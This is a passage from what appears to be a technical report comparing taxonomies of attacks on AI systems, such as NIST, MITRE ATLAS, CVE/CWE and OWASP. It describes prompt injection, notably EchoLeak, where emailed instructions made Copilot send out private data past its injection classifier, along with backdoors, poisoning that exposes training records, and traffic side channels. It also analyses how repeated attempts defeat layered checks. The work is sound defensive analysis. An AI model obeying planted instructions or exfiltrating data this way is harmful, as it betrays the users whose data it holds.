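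Repeated attempts weaken this protection. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.018)ⁿ, or about 84% for 100 attempts. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and found that attackers seldom succeeded the first time, even when they knew every component. They recommend that a system stop responding after several bad inputs. If the marketplace closed an account after three rejected listings, the seller's chance of success per account would be about 5%.

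Independence is a strong assumption. The exact rate is

P(F) × P(M | F) × P(H | F and M),

where F, M and H mean that the listing gets past the filter, the model and the human moderator. The second term is the model's failure rate on listings that got past the filter, which may differ from its rate on all listings. Suppose a fifth of the seller's listings are careful imitations of ordinary ones, posted from old accounts, and the rest are crude.

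| Listings | Share | Pass the filter | Fool the model | Pass the moderator | Pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Crude | 80% | 0% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

Each check still has the same overall pass rate, but 10% of listings now pass every check, more than five times as many as before. This is the worst possible result for these pass rates, since a system can't let through more listings than its strictest check does. A seller who makes only careful listings needs two attempts on average to get one through.

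Checks in real systems often depend on one another. A moderator who sees that the classifier approved a photo may look at it less carefully. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities often came from the programmed logic that combined the outputs of several models, and that making each model more accurate wouldn't fix them. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models received data they weren't designed for. A company should therefore test attacks on the whole system, or measure each check only on the inputs that got past the earlier ones.

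Published success rates may also overstate how well attacks work against the model alone. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Its own results suggest that such attacks work less well against commercial cloud services, and it attributes the difference to common mistakes in evaluating the attacks.

### How permissions change the cost of an error

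A rare model error can cause greater losses than a common one if the system gives the model enough authority. The table compares the marketplace with a hypothetical email assistant, against which planted instructions succeed in only 0.1% of attempts. The comparison covers 10,000 attempts and uses invented losses.

| System | Successes | Loss per success | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, 1.8% success | 180 | $50 | $9,000 |
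| Assistant that drafts replies for approval | 10 | $5 | $50 |
| Assistant that sends mail | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Assistant that pays invoices of up to $20,000 | 10 | $20,000 | $200,000 |

If all three assistants used the same model, they would get the same score on a model-level test. Limiting payments to $200 would reduce the last total to $2,000 without changing the model.

### Reading the shape of encrypted conversations

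Some attacks don't fit naturally in a taxonomy that covers only the model. For example, chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words, but someone watching the connection, such as an internet provider, can still see the size of each piece and when it arrives.

In November 2025, Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft described Whisper Leak, an attack in which an eavesdropper uses the sizes and timing of encrypted replies to guess the topic of a conversation. They trained classifiers on this data and tested them on 28 language models. In a test that assumed 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, the classifiers for many of the models found 5–20% of the sensitive conversations with no false alarms.

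The leak arises because the length and timing of a reply depend on its content, and sending the reply in pieces exposes both. This happens even though the model answers correctly and the encryption keeps the text secret as designed. McDonald and Bar Or tested padding the pieces with random data, sending several tokens together and adding decoy packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. All three change how the service transmits text, so the company running the service has to apply them.

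In NIST's taxonomy, the attacker's goal would be privacy compromise, but none of the four capabilities listed for generative AI covers listening to network traffic. An eavesdropper may use query access to collect sample traffic beforehand, but sends the model nothing during the attack. NIST does include electromagnetic side channels, which is a precedent for including network eavesdropping, although the secret in those attacks belongs to the model's owner rather than the user.

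### Choosing a unit

Model-level entries are easier to measure because two laboratories can run the same attack on the same model and compare results without access to a company's account filters or moderators. The results also transfer between products. If a particular kind of text makes an open-weight model ignore its instructions, every company that uses the model has reason to check for the problem.

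System-level entries are closer to what investigators find after an incident, and they show where someone could have intervened. A report on a flaw such as EchoLeak has to explain how text from a stranger reached a particular product and what the product could then disclose. But one model-level weakness could produce 5,000 system-level entries if 1,000 companies each built a product on the model and each product had five paths to harm. Many would be out of date once a tool or permission changed, and companies would keep some secret.

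Bitton and colleagues combine the two by extending MulVAL, a program that works out the steps an attacker could take through a company's network, to include attacks on machine learning. The program can then link an attack on a model to ordinary steps, such as breaking into the computer that stores the training data. A shared taxonomy could list such steps, with the access each requires and the change it causes, and each company could then work out the paths through its own product.

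## Organizing principle: attackers, vulnerabilities, assets or harms

A company can consult several public lists to work out how someone could attack its product, but the lists differ in what each entry describes. Suppose an AI assistant leaks a customer's contract because a stranger planted instructions in an email. Depending on the list, the relevant entry might be the act of planting instructions, the assistant's failure to tell instructions from data, the contract itself, or the customer's loss of privacy. A list's organizing principle is the kind of thing its entries describe: attacker actions, weaknesses, assets or harms.

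### Four kinds of entry

| Principle | One entry is | Examples | Question it answers | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An action | MITRE ATLAS | What might an attacker do, and what might come next? | Security analysts, people who stage test attacks |
| Vulnerability | A weakness | CVE, CWE, most of OWASP's list for language model applications | What is wrong with this product? | Developers, staff who install patches |
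| Asset | A component to protect | ENISA's 2020 threat landscape, the OWASP AI Exchange matrix | What do we have that someone could steal or damage? | System owners, risk managers |
| Harm | An outcome | MIT AI Risk Repository, NIST AI 600-1 | What could go wrong for people? | Policymakers, risk officers |

MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. It modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older list of the methods that network intruders use. A tactic in ATLAS is what the attacker wants from one step, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics and 66 techniques for version 5.0.0, released in September 2025. The new techniques included poisoning an agent's memory and sending data out through its tools. Leung and colleagues report 16 tactics and 84 techniques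 in version 5.1.0, released in November. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* dates version 5.4.0 to February 2026, and MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, so citations of ATLAS techniques should include the version.

ATLAS suits an analyst who has found one suspicious step and wants to know what to look for next. It has no natural place for harm without an attacker, such as when a hiring model rejects good candidates because of its training data.

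A CVE number identifies one flaw in a particular product, while a CWE class covers every flaw of one type, such as all buffer overflows (bugs that let a program write past the end of its memory). *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) orders these from specific to general, starting with an instance (one server that runs a flawed program), followed by the CVE number and then the CWE class.

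A CVE number can determine whether anyone acts on a flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) accepts only flaws that have one, and Spring and colleagues explain that when government rules tell federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in that database. Neither CVE nor CWE handles attacks that use a product as intended. For example, a customer who copies a model by sending ordinary paid queries may not exploit any flaw that a patch could remove.

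OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its list of the ten most serious web application risks, publishes a similar top ten for language model applications. The 2025 edition mixes weaknesses (improper output handling), attacker actions (prompt injection) and outcomes (misinformation). One event can therefore belong under several entries, which would make the list a poor basis for counting incidents. It works better for its main purpose, as a reading list for developers with limited time.

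Some taxonomies start from an inventory of assets. The December 2020 AI threat landscape from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sorts assets into data, models, actors, processes, tools and environments, and artefacts. The report predates today's language model assistants, so a user has to decide where a system prompt or an agent's memory belongs. The OWASP AI Exchange, a continually updated online guide, has a matrix that pairs assets with security properties, such as the confidentiality of training data, and lists the threats to each pair.

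A system's owner can use an asset inventory without knowing who might attack, but the inventory tends to miss people outside the system. If someone uses a video generator to make a fake film of a teacher, the teacher is harmed but may not be listed, since the teacher isn't one of the generator's components.

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks described in other documents. It began in August 2024 with 777 risks and has since more than doubled. It classifies each risk by the entity that causes it (a human, an AI system or other), whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. NIST's AI 600-1, from July 2024, lists 12 risks of generative AI, including data privacy, environmental impacts and confabulation (confidently stating false things). Both lists can include accidents, but neither identifies which component an engineer should change. For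 example, a stolen database and a chatbot that leaks personal data may both count as a loss of privacy, even though the fixes differ.

### What gets onto a list

Since version 5.0.0, MITRE has labeled each ATLAS technique with the kind of evidence for it. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a test attack or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it in an incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users sort techniques by this label.

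Listing only realized techniques would leave out a new threat until it had a victim, while listing everything feasible could direct defenders to attacks that real attackers never use. Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence about phishing makes the second risk plausible. The label lets ATLAS include a laboratory result early without presenting it as common. But the label applies to the technique as a whole, so a technique that attackers have used against chatbots is "realized" even if nobody has tried it on a medical scanner.

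Which attacks are included also depends on who reports them. Cunningham and Dotter credit 16 organizations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks, with supporting a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. These organizations are in a good position to see attacks on large companies, but they probably see fewer attacks on people who use AI at home.

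CVE doesn't require an attack for an issue to count as a vulnerability. The rules that Spring and colleagues quote left the decision largely to the organizations that assign CVE numbers, of which there were about 120 in 2020. An issue had to count if the product's owner considered it a vulnerability, should count if the assigning organization found that it violated the product's security policy, and might count if someone reported it as a new flaw with a negative impact.

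Later rules give the most appropriate assigner, often the product's own maker, a time-limited right of first refusal, according to notes by the CVE Program (2024). A company that treats a jailbreak as a breach of its terms of use rather than a vulnerability may therefore see no reason to request a CVE number for it.

The MIT repository includes risks described in the documents it covers, whether or not they have happened. A new threat may therefore be listed years before any incident. The number of entries on a subject measures how often people have written about it rather than how often it occurs.

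### EchoLeak in four kinds of list

EchoLeak, a zero-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider hide instructions in an email that made the assistant send out private data from a company's mail and documents. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that one email was enough, although the attack had to get past several protections, including a classifier for planted instructions and a feature that removed links. The security company Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Willison (2025) noted on 11 June that the fix had been released.

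According to Microsoft's official description in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot" lets an unauthorized attacker "disclose information over a network". The weakness class is CWE-74, injection, which covers programs that pass on text without neutralizing the parts that another component will treat as commands. Microsoft originally chose the narrower CWE-77, command injection, which still appears in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a copy last modified in August 2025.

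The record has two official scores on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates severity from 0 to 10:

| Assessment | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
| Does the damage cross a security boundary? | Yes | No |
| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

Both assessors agree that the attack works over a network, is easy, and needs neither an account nor any action by the victim. Changing only NVD's answer about the boundary would raise its score from 7.5 to 8.6, while changing only its answer about integrity would raise it to 8.2. Most of the gap therefore comes from whether Copilot and the data it exposed fall under one security authority or two, so the unit of analysis affects the score even within a single vulnerability record.

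The next table adds placements in other lists. Placements marked "unofficial" are based on comparing the incident with the list's definitions, not on a decision by the list's maintainers.

| Principle | List | Entry that fits EchoLeak | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | Official |
| Vulnerability | CWE | CWE-74, injection | Official |
| Vulnerability | CWE | CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection | Unofficial |
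| Attacker | ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, followed by exfiltration | Unofficial |
| Asset | ENISA 2020 | Data, and the model that processes it | Unofficial |
| Asset | OWASP AI Exchange | Integrity of the model's behaviour, with a loss of confidentiality for the data it reads | Unofficial |
| Harm | MIT repository | Loss of privacy, and attacks on AI systems | Unofficial |
| Harm | NIST AI 600-1 | Data privacy, and information security | Unofficial |

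Leung and colleagues also classify EchoLeak as indirect prompt injection. Their catalogue draws on OWASP and MITRE, but the classification is their own, made for a study of insurance.

Classifying the incident by attacker lays out the steps in sequence, so a defender can look for places to interrupt it. Classifying it by asset identifies which documents the customer needs to keep away from Copilot. Classifying it by harm is the least certain, because the result on MIT's causal axes depends on what counts as the cause. If the cause is the person who wrote the email, the entity is human and the intent deliberate, but if it is Copilot sending the data, the entity is an AI system and the leak is unintentional.

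It is also doubtful that EchoLeak harmed anyone. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in June 2025. EchoLeak belongs in a list of possible harms, but a database of actual harms would have had no reason to include it. If EchoLeak were the only evidence, the technique would count as "demonstrated" under ATLAS's definitions.

### Learned behaviour in vulnerability records

Vulnerability management works best when a flaw belongs to identifiable versions of a program. Spring and colleagues give the example of a scanner that detects version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, looks it up, finds that CVE-2017-9788 applies and recommends a newer version. Some flaws in AI products fit this routine. GCVE's *CWE-1427* includes a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that let an attacker read a private issue. The record lists the affected versions, such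 as those from 17.8 up to but not including 17.8.2, so an administrator can see at once whether to update.

EchoLeak's record has a hyphen in place of a version number. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, and the record marks the flaw as exclusive to a hosted service, so customers had no version to check and nothing to install. The record also includes an automated forecast of exploitation, which Copilot customers can't act on. In November 2026, 17 months after the fix, it still put the chance of exploitation activity in the next 30 days at about 7%, higher than for roughly 94% of scored flaws.

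Hosting is only part of the difficulty, since an ordinary online calendar would also lack a version number that customers can check. Learned behaviour causes problems even when customers have the model on their own computers. When a model reads a stop sign with stickers on it as a speed limit sign, thousands or millions of parameters produce that answer together, and no single one is the mistake.

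Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes the flaw less harmful but leaves it in place. Retraining the model on pictures of stickers is usually closer to a mitigation, because the new version may read those signs correctly and still fail on a different pattern. Users would then benefit from upgrading to version 2, but the upgrade wouldn't justify marking the vulnerability as closed.

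The weakness may not belong to a single model. In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center, where some of Spring's group worked, published a note explaining that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors) give almost any wrong answer. The note had an internal number but no CVE number. A CVE number for the training method would cover an enormous number of products in one record, with no known remedy.

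CVE-2004-2761 is a precedent because it covers a weakness in MD5, an algorithm for making short codes that identify files. But people could replace MD5 with a stronger algorithm, and no comparable replacement exists for ordinary model training. Under CVE's rules, a flaw also gets its own number only if it can be fixed independently of other flaws. That rule is hard to apply to a model, because retraining the model to remove one error can change its answers elsewhere.

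Spring's group nevertheless thought CVE numbers might be worth the awkwardness, because they would give academic researchers and system operators a common way to refer to a problem. Ordinary programming errors in machine learning software, such as a buffer overflow in the TensorFlow library, already fit the CVE system, but flaws in what a model has learned are harder to fit.

The CVE Program has since removed one obstacle. In its 2024 notes, it describes number assignment as "technology-neutral", explicitly including AI. But in January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported that a survey by its AI Working Group had produced surprisingly mixed results, which suggests that people still disagreed about what an AI-related vulnerability is. The group later drafted a playbook on prompt injection and on model files that run harmful code when loaded. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting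 Minutes*, the group found that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

This emphasis suits the record format, because an application has an owner who can change it. As a result, the records will also contain more information about products such as Copilot than about weaknesses that many products share. Participants at a July 2026 conference still saw gaps in how records identify products and how organizations assign numbers, and the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) report no clear consensus on the scope of broader changes.

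CWE has moved further, because a type of weakness doesn't need a version or a fix. In 2020 its only entry about adversarial machine learning was CWE-1039, for recognition systems that handle altered inputs badly. Spring and colleagues compared this with a list of 11 deliberate failure modes from researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, and concluded that at least ten more classes were needed. Three later additions concern generative AI instead:

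- CWE-1426 covers failure to validate a generative model's output. In version 4.17, CWE discouraged people from using it for actual vulnerabilities.
- CWE-1427 covers prompts that an application builds from outside data in such a way that the model can't distinguish user input from the developer's instructions. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024) dates its release to November 2024, seven months before Microsoft published EchoLeak's record under a different class.
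- CWE-1434 covers insecure settings for how a generative model produces its output. CWE (2025) announced it in September 2025.

None of the three closely matches poisoning, membership inference or model stealing, which were all on the 2020 list. CWE has a category that groups AI-specific weaknesses but prohibits assigning it to real vulnerabilities, so an analyst has to choose a specific class or fall back on a general one such as injection.

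### Why crosswalks are many-to-many

A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one list with those of another so that people can convert records between them. CWE-1427 already has such a link, since its references include the prompt injection entry in OWASP's list. Those two entries match well because they describe nearly the same thing, but most pairs match less well when the lists have different organizing principles.

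An attack exploits a vulnerability to reach an asset and cause a harm, and each step can lead to several others. Indirect prompt injection can cause a privacy leak, an unauthorized payment or a false summary. A privacy leak can also come from membership inference or a malicious plug-in, and a false summary from poisoned training data. The relationship between attacks and harms is therefore many-to-many.

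This makes incident counts hard to convert. Suppose a company has filed 30 incidents under indirect prompt injection, and a crosswalk links that technique to three harms. If the company counts each incident under all three, it will report 90 harms. If it assigns them all to the most obvious one, such as privacy leaks, it will report 30 privacy leaks when there may have been none. The company has to check the original incident reports to find out which harms occurred, because the crosswalk lists only the possible ones.

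Even a list organized by one principle can hide such links in its numbering. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) arranges 40 techniques under 19 attacker objectives, and each technique's number ties it to one objective. Direct prompt injection, for example, comes under goal hijacking. Chang and colleagues warn that techniques often serve several objectives or are only intermediate steps. Someone who took the numbers as a complete mapping would conclude that direct prompt injection has nothing to do with, say, stealing data.

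The insurance study by Leung and colleagues is a larger crosswalk that pairs each of 55 threats with each of 26 insurance products and exclusions, for a total of 1,430 pairs. An AI-related loss might count as a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional mistake or a crime, so it could fall under several policies or none. Insurance almost always treats direct and indirect prompt injection alike, although security lists separate them, while two threats that look similar to a security team may fall under different policies.

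Three people independently coded each pair from the same evidence, then settled disagreements by discussion or by choosing the more cautious code. This takes a lot of work, and the result will need revising whenever a list or a policy changes.

Comparisons between lists also go out of date quickly. In December 2025, Chang and colleagues rated ATLAS "No" for coverage of multiple agents and tools, although MITRE had added several techniques for agents and their tools that September. They rated their own framework "Yes" on all seven of their criteria. Their table may still help readers find topics to check, but a buyer shouldn't choose a framework based on it.

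For a single incident, it is usually safer to file the original report separately in each list than to convert one filing into another. A shared identifier can connect the filings. For example, a reader can search for CVE-2025-32711 to see how an analyst classified EchoLeak's techniques, assets and harms, without assuming that the categories match. Incidents without a CVE number, including most jailbreaks, need another identifier.

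## Trees, matrices and attribute lists: how the axes are combined

There are three common ways to combine the axes of an attack taxonomy. A tree splits attacks along one axis and then splits each group along the next. A matrix crosses two axes in a table. An attribute list gives each attack its own record with a value for every axis.

### NIST's tree

NIST first separates predictive from generative AI. Within each, it splits attacks by goal, then by the capability an attacker needs, and then names the attack. Evasion, for example, is under predictive AI, then integrity, then testing data control.

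The 2025 edition added an index that gives each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. Vassilev (2025), the taxonomy's first author, explains in the talk *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* that the index lets people refer to attacks precisely and helps companies build products that check compliance. The index leaves out the capability level and lists attacks directly under each goal.

| Heading in the index | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
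|---|---|---|
| Availability | 4 | 3 |
| Integrity | 7 | 6 |
| Privacy | 4 | 9 |
| Misuse | No heading | 1 |
| Supply chain | 1 | 1 |
| Total listings | 16 | 20 |
| Different identifiers | 15 | 13 |

The 36 listings contain 23 different identifiers, five of which appear in both halves. The repeats are deliberate, because one technique can serve several goals. In the generative half, prompt injection is listed under all four goals and indirect prompt injection under three.

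NIST has two ways of numbering an attack that appears under more than one heading. Prompt injection is NISTAML.018 everywhere, but model poisoning is .011 under availability, .026 under integrity and .051 under supply chain. Readers can therefore tell the heading from a model poisoning identifier but not from .018, which starts with the digits for availability but also covers a user who uses prompt injection to get a fraudulent letter. A compliance tool should store the heading together with the attack, which gives 31 pairs.

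The index also doesn't match the text and diagrams in places. "Training Data Attacks" (.037) is listed under privacy, but the identifier marks a passage about poisoning during training. NIST's diagram of generative attacks includes jailbreaking, fine-tuning circumvention and model extraction, but the generative index has no entry for any of them. Someone who wants to report that a customer fine-tuned a downloaded model to remove its refusals has no exact identifier to cite.

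Neither of NIST's diagrams has a circle for supply chain, which is a way to reach the attacker's goals rather than a goal itself. Supply chain is probably listed beside the goals in the index because the index has no capability level, where it would fit better.

In June 2025 NIST announced an error on page x, which contains the whole predictive list and the start of the generative one. The notice doesn't identify the error, so the totals above are based on the index as published. The November 2026 draft puts attacks on agents in a separate index, so attacks that apply to both agents and other systems may need even more listings. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026.

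### How the order of the axes changes the neighbours

In a tree, the first axis determines which attacks are grouped together and which are separated. Suppose there are six attacks, one for each combination of three goals and two stages. One of them is a backdoor that makes a model reveal private records when the trigger appears.

| Attack | Goal | Stage | Neighbours if goal comes first | Neighbours if stage comes first |
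|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning that ruins accuracy | Availability | Training | Sponge examples | Both backdoors |
| Sponge examples | Availability | Deployment | Poisoning that ruins accuracy | Evasion, membership inference |
| Backdoor that causes wrong labels | Integrity | Training | Evasion | Poisoning that ruins accuracy, leaking backdoor |
| Evasion | Integrity | Deployment | Backdoor that causes wrong labels | Sponge examples, membership inference |
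| Backdoor that leaks records | Privacy | Training | Membership inference | Poisoning that ruins accuracy, backdoor that causes wrong labels |
| Membership inference | Privacy | Deployment | Leaking backdoor | Sponge examples, evasion |

Six attacks make 15 pairs. A tree that splits by goal first groups three of these pairs together, and a tree that splits by stage first groups six others.

The goal-first tree suits someone who must keep a service running, because it groups the two availability attacks. It separates the two backdoors, even though a developer might find both by inspecting the same training data. The stage-first tree suits the developer, but the person responsible for availability has to search both branches. Four axes can be ordered in 24 ways, and a printed tree can use only one.

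### A matrix with six cells

In a matrix, no axis has to come first. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) classifies attacks by how and where they compromise a system. The group, from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, wanted a simple classification for engineers who have to secure a system.

| | Training data | Input | Model |
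|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Publishing false data to sway a financial forecast | Altering a stop sign so that a model reads it as a speed limit | Publishing a model with hidden behaviour for others to adopt |
| Extraction | Finding out whose records were in the training data | Working out a patient's details from the dose a model recommends | Copying a model's parameters or behaviour |

The middle cell of the bottom row is the most useful because it is easy to overlook. The secret there is the input of someone using the finished model. NIST's predictive index covers secrets in the training data and the model but has no entry for an attack on that secret. Whisper Leak, in which an eavesdropper guesses the topic of an encrypted conversation, comes close to this attack.

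In the top row, the "where" axis identifies what the attacker alters, and in the bottom row, what the attacker learns. Attackers usually extract training data by querying the finished model, so a company that looked for them in its data store would probably not find them.

McGraw and colleagues also give a rule for systems that keep learning, where an input may become training data. An attack is input manipulation if it affects how the system treats the malicious input itself, and data manipulation if it affects how the system treats later inputs. The rule makes it easier to assign attacks to columns consistently, though a single spam message can still have both effects.

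The matrix's six cells don't cover every attack. Its rows stand for integrity and confidentiality, so an input that only makes a model slower fits neither. The group's own list of the ten main risks includes tampering with a model's output on its way to the user, but the matrix has no output column. It also mostly leaves out attacks on infrastructure. Adding the three levels of attacker knowledge would turn the six cells into 18, too many to fit comfortably in a flat table.

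### A record for every attack

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang coded the papers in their survey on five fields. This is how their scheme might describe a planted hotel review that makes the travel company's booking assistant cancel a reservation:

| Field | Possible values | Values for the planted review |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle stage | 8 | Retrieval and memory; prompting and inference; tool execution |
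| Security objective | 8 | Integrity; agency control |
| Attacker capability | 10 | Write access to the documents the system retrieves |
| Attack mechanism | 12 | Injection; retrieval manipulation; tool misuse |
| Defence layer | 11 | Retrieval controls; privilege isolation |

The record includes all three stages, whereas a tree would have to list the attack three times. An analyst can later sort the records by any field, so nobody has to choose the order of the axes in advance.

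Knowledge has no field of its own. "White-box access" is instead listed among the ten capabilities, alongside things an attacker can change. The defence layer field describes the defender's options, so its value for an attack may change when someone invents a new defence, even though the attack stays the same.

Allowing several values per field also makes exact agreement between analysts difficult. The first four fields amount to 8 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 38 yes-or-no questions. If two analysts agree on each answer 95% of the time, independently of the others, they will disagree on about two answers per record, but their complete records will match only 0.95³⁸ ≈ 14% of the time. Comparing answers field by field is fairer and shows which definitions need work.

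### Impossible cells

Multiplying the axes gives the number of cells a full grid would need. NIST's predictive taxonomy has three goals, three levels of knowledge, two stages and six capabilities. One of the six, label limit, is really a restriction, so that leaves five and

3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 90 cells.

Many combinations of categories can't contain an attack, because a category on one axis rules out categories on another. In the next table, every attacker can send ordinary queries, so "query access" means the attacker has no other capability.

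| Dependence between axes | Cells removed | Cells left |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control belongs to the training stage and testing data control to deployment | 18 | 72 |
| Anyone who sets a model's parameters knows them, so model control is never black-box | 6 | 66 |
| A white-box attacker who already has the training data and the model has no secret left to steal | 8 | 58 |
| An altered input leaves nothing behind in a finished model, so testing data control doesn't help an attack on privacy | 2 | 56 |

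The third rule depends on NIST's general definition of white-box, which includes the training data. Under the narrower definition in NIST's evasion chapter, a white-box attacker may still want to know who was in the training data, so 63 cells remain instead of 56.

Stage adds little to the grid once capability is known. NIST's overview links control of training data, parameters and code to the training stage, and it links evasion and queries to deployment. If each capability belonged to only one stage, 35 of the 56 cells would remain and the stage axis would be redundant.

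But the other 21 are possible. An intruder could change the weights of a model that is already running, or tamper with the library that runs it. A participant in federated learning has the current model in order to compute updates, so they could query it for traces of other people's data before training ends. The first two are close to ordinary computer intrusion. The third is a machine learning attack, which NIST leaves out because it chose to focus on privacy compromises at deployment.

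### Empty cells that could be filled

A smaller grid of goals and capabilities is easier to search. It has 3 × 5 = 15 cells. NIST's overview of predictive attacks pairs integrity with all five capabilities, availability with three and privacy only with query access. Of the six empty cells, the fourth rule excludes one. Possible attacks for the other five are:

| Goal | Capability | Attack to look for |
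|---|---|---|
| Availability | Testing data control | A roadside poster that overloads a car's vision model, made by someone who can't query it |
| Availability | Source code control | A tampered library that makes each prediction slower |
| Privacy | Training data control | Poisoned examples that make it easier to infer facts about the rest of the data |
| Privacy | Model control | A backdoor that makes a classifier give away records |
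| Privacy | Source code control | A tampered training library that makes a model memorize what it should forget |

Some of these cells are empty only because of how NIST draws the tree. For example, NIST notes that poisoning can help property inference, but its tree connects property inference only with queries. All three privacy attacks in the table require the attacker to query the model after it has been altered, so an axis that records one capability per attack will tend to miss them.

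The generative index already lists backdoor poisoning under privacy, while the predictive index lists it only under integrity, so the fourth row is a good candidate for testing on classifiers. Testing the poster attack is less urgent, because someone who can put up posters beside a road has simpler ways to disrupt traffic.

Blanks in other tables may mean something different. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang cross 11 families of attack with their eight security objectives and fill 42 of the 88 cells. They fill a cell only when the effect is frequent and primary. For example, they leave indirect prompt injection blank under availability, although NIST lists it there. A good deal of published work covers attacks that fall in the 46 blank cells.

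A tree is the worst form for finding combinations with no listed attacks. It normally shows only the branches that contain attacks, so a missing combination leaves no visible gap.

### What each form costs

| | Tree | Matrix | Attribute list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | Easy to browse for readers whose question matches the first axis | Easiest to take in, with two short axes | Needs a form to fill in and software to search |
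| Repeatability | A disagreement at the first split puts the attack in another branch | Good if the compiler gives rules for borderline cases | Whole records seldom match, but single fields may |
| Length | Grows with repeats: 36 listings for 23 identifiers at NIST | Multiplies with each new axis | One record per attack, with one more field per axis |

Anyone compiling a taxonomy who has time for the work should record the attacks as an attribute list and produce the other forms from it. Sorting the records by goal and then by capability gives a tree much like NIST's, and counting them by any two fields gives a matrix that shows which combinations have no recorded attacks. The full records can't be rebuilt from those forms. NIST's index, for example, omits the capabilities and, for most attacks, the attacker's knowledge.

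## Attacks that fit several categories or none

A record that allows several values per field can describe almost any attack, but it doesn't show why an attack needs several values. The taxonomy may combine two facts that an analyst should record separately, its list of goals may be too short, or the attacker may really have done several things. Whoever maintains the taxonomy can add a category, add an axis or list the attack more than once. Each option has drawbacks, and the right choice depends on why the attack is hard to classify.

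### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

Poisoning usually damages a model or changes its behaviour, so taxonomies mostly classify it as an availability or integrity attack. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) instead uses poisoning to learn secrets from training data that other people contributed. The attacker adds some examples to the training set once and can then only query the finished model.

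For example, a classifier might give each input the most common label among its five nearest training examples. An attacker can plant examples around one person's record so that the vote is 3–2 for the right label if the record is in the training data and 3–2 for a wrong label if it isn't. A single query then reveals whether the record is there. The attacker can't be this certain with a neural network, but can still choose examples that give the target record more influence on the model. Planting many copies of the record itself would be useless, because the model would memorize it whether or not the original was in the data.

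| Attack | Poisoned data | Result without poisoning | Result with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on small photographs, wrongly accusing one non-member in 1,000 | 8 examples (0.02%) | Identifies 7% of members | Identifies 59% |
| Recovering a six-digit secret from a language model | 64 sentences | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses |

Tramèr and colleagues also express the second result as exposure, in bits:

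exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank),

where rank is the position of the true secret in the attacker's list of guesses. A six-digit secret has a million possible values, so the maximum exposure is 19.9 bits. Poisoning raises it from 6.8 bits to 12.1. The gain was largest for records that had been well protected before, since unusual records leak a good deal even without poisoning.

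An attacker who controls a large share of the training data can threaten the privacy of everyone else's records at once. Suppose two hospitals use a cryptographic method to train a joint model without showing each other their patients' records. One hospital can follow the protocol exactly and still contribute poisoned data. When the attacker controlled half of the training set, poisoning cut the error rate of membership inference on all the other records by a factor of eight.

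NIST's predictive index lists data poisoning only under availability and membership inference only under privacy. Listing this attack, which combines the two, in both places would hide how its parts depend on each other. The eight poisoned examples reveal nothing to someone who can't query the model, and the queries work much less well without the examples. Anyone counting the entries would also count the attack twice. A new category called "privacy poisoning" would describe the attack correctly, but the same reasoning would justify a name for every pairing of a capability with a goal. With NIST's three predictive goals and five usable capabilities, that could mean 15 names.

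Keeping means and goal on separate axes is simpler. In the 12-cell grid that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2011, the attack with eight examples is causative, targeted and aimed at privacy, and the attack by the dishonest hospital differs only in that it is indiscriminate. The grid had a place for both 11 years before Tramèr's group demonstrated them. It doesn't show that the attacker needs both query access and influence over the training data, which matters to a defender because blocking either one stops the attack. Differential privacy also works, since it protects records even in a poisoned dataset. Filters that remove odd training examples may help too, though Tramèr's group made no attempt to hide its examples, and a more careful attacker might hide them.

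### Making a model do someone else's work

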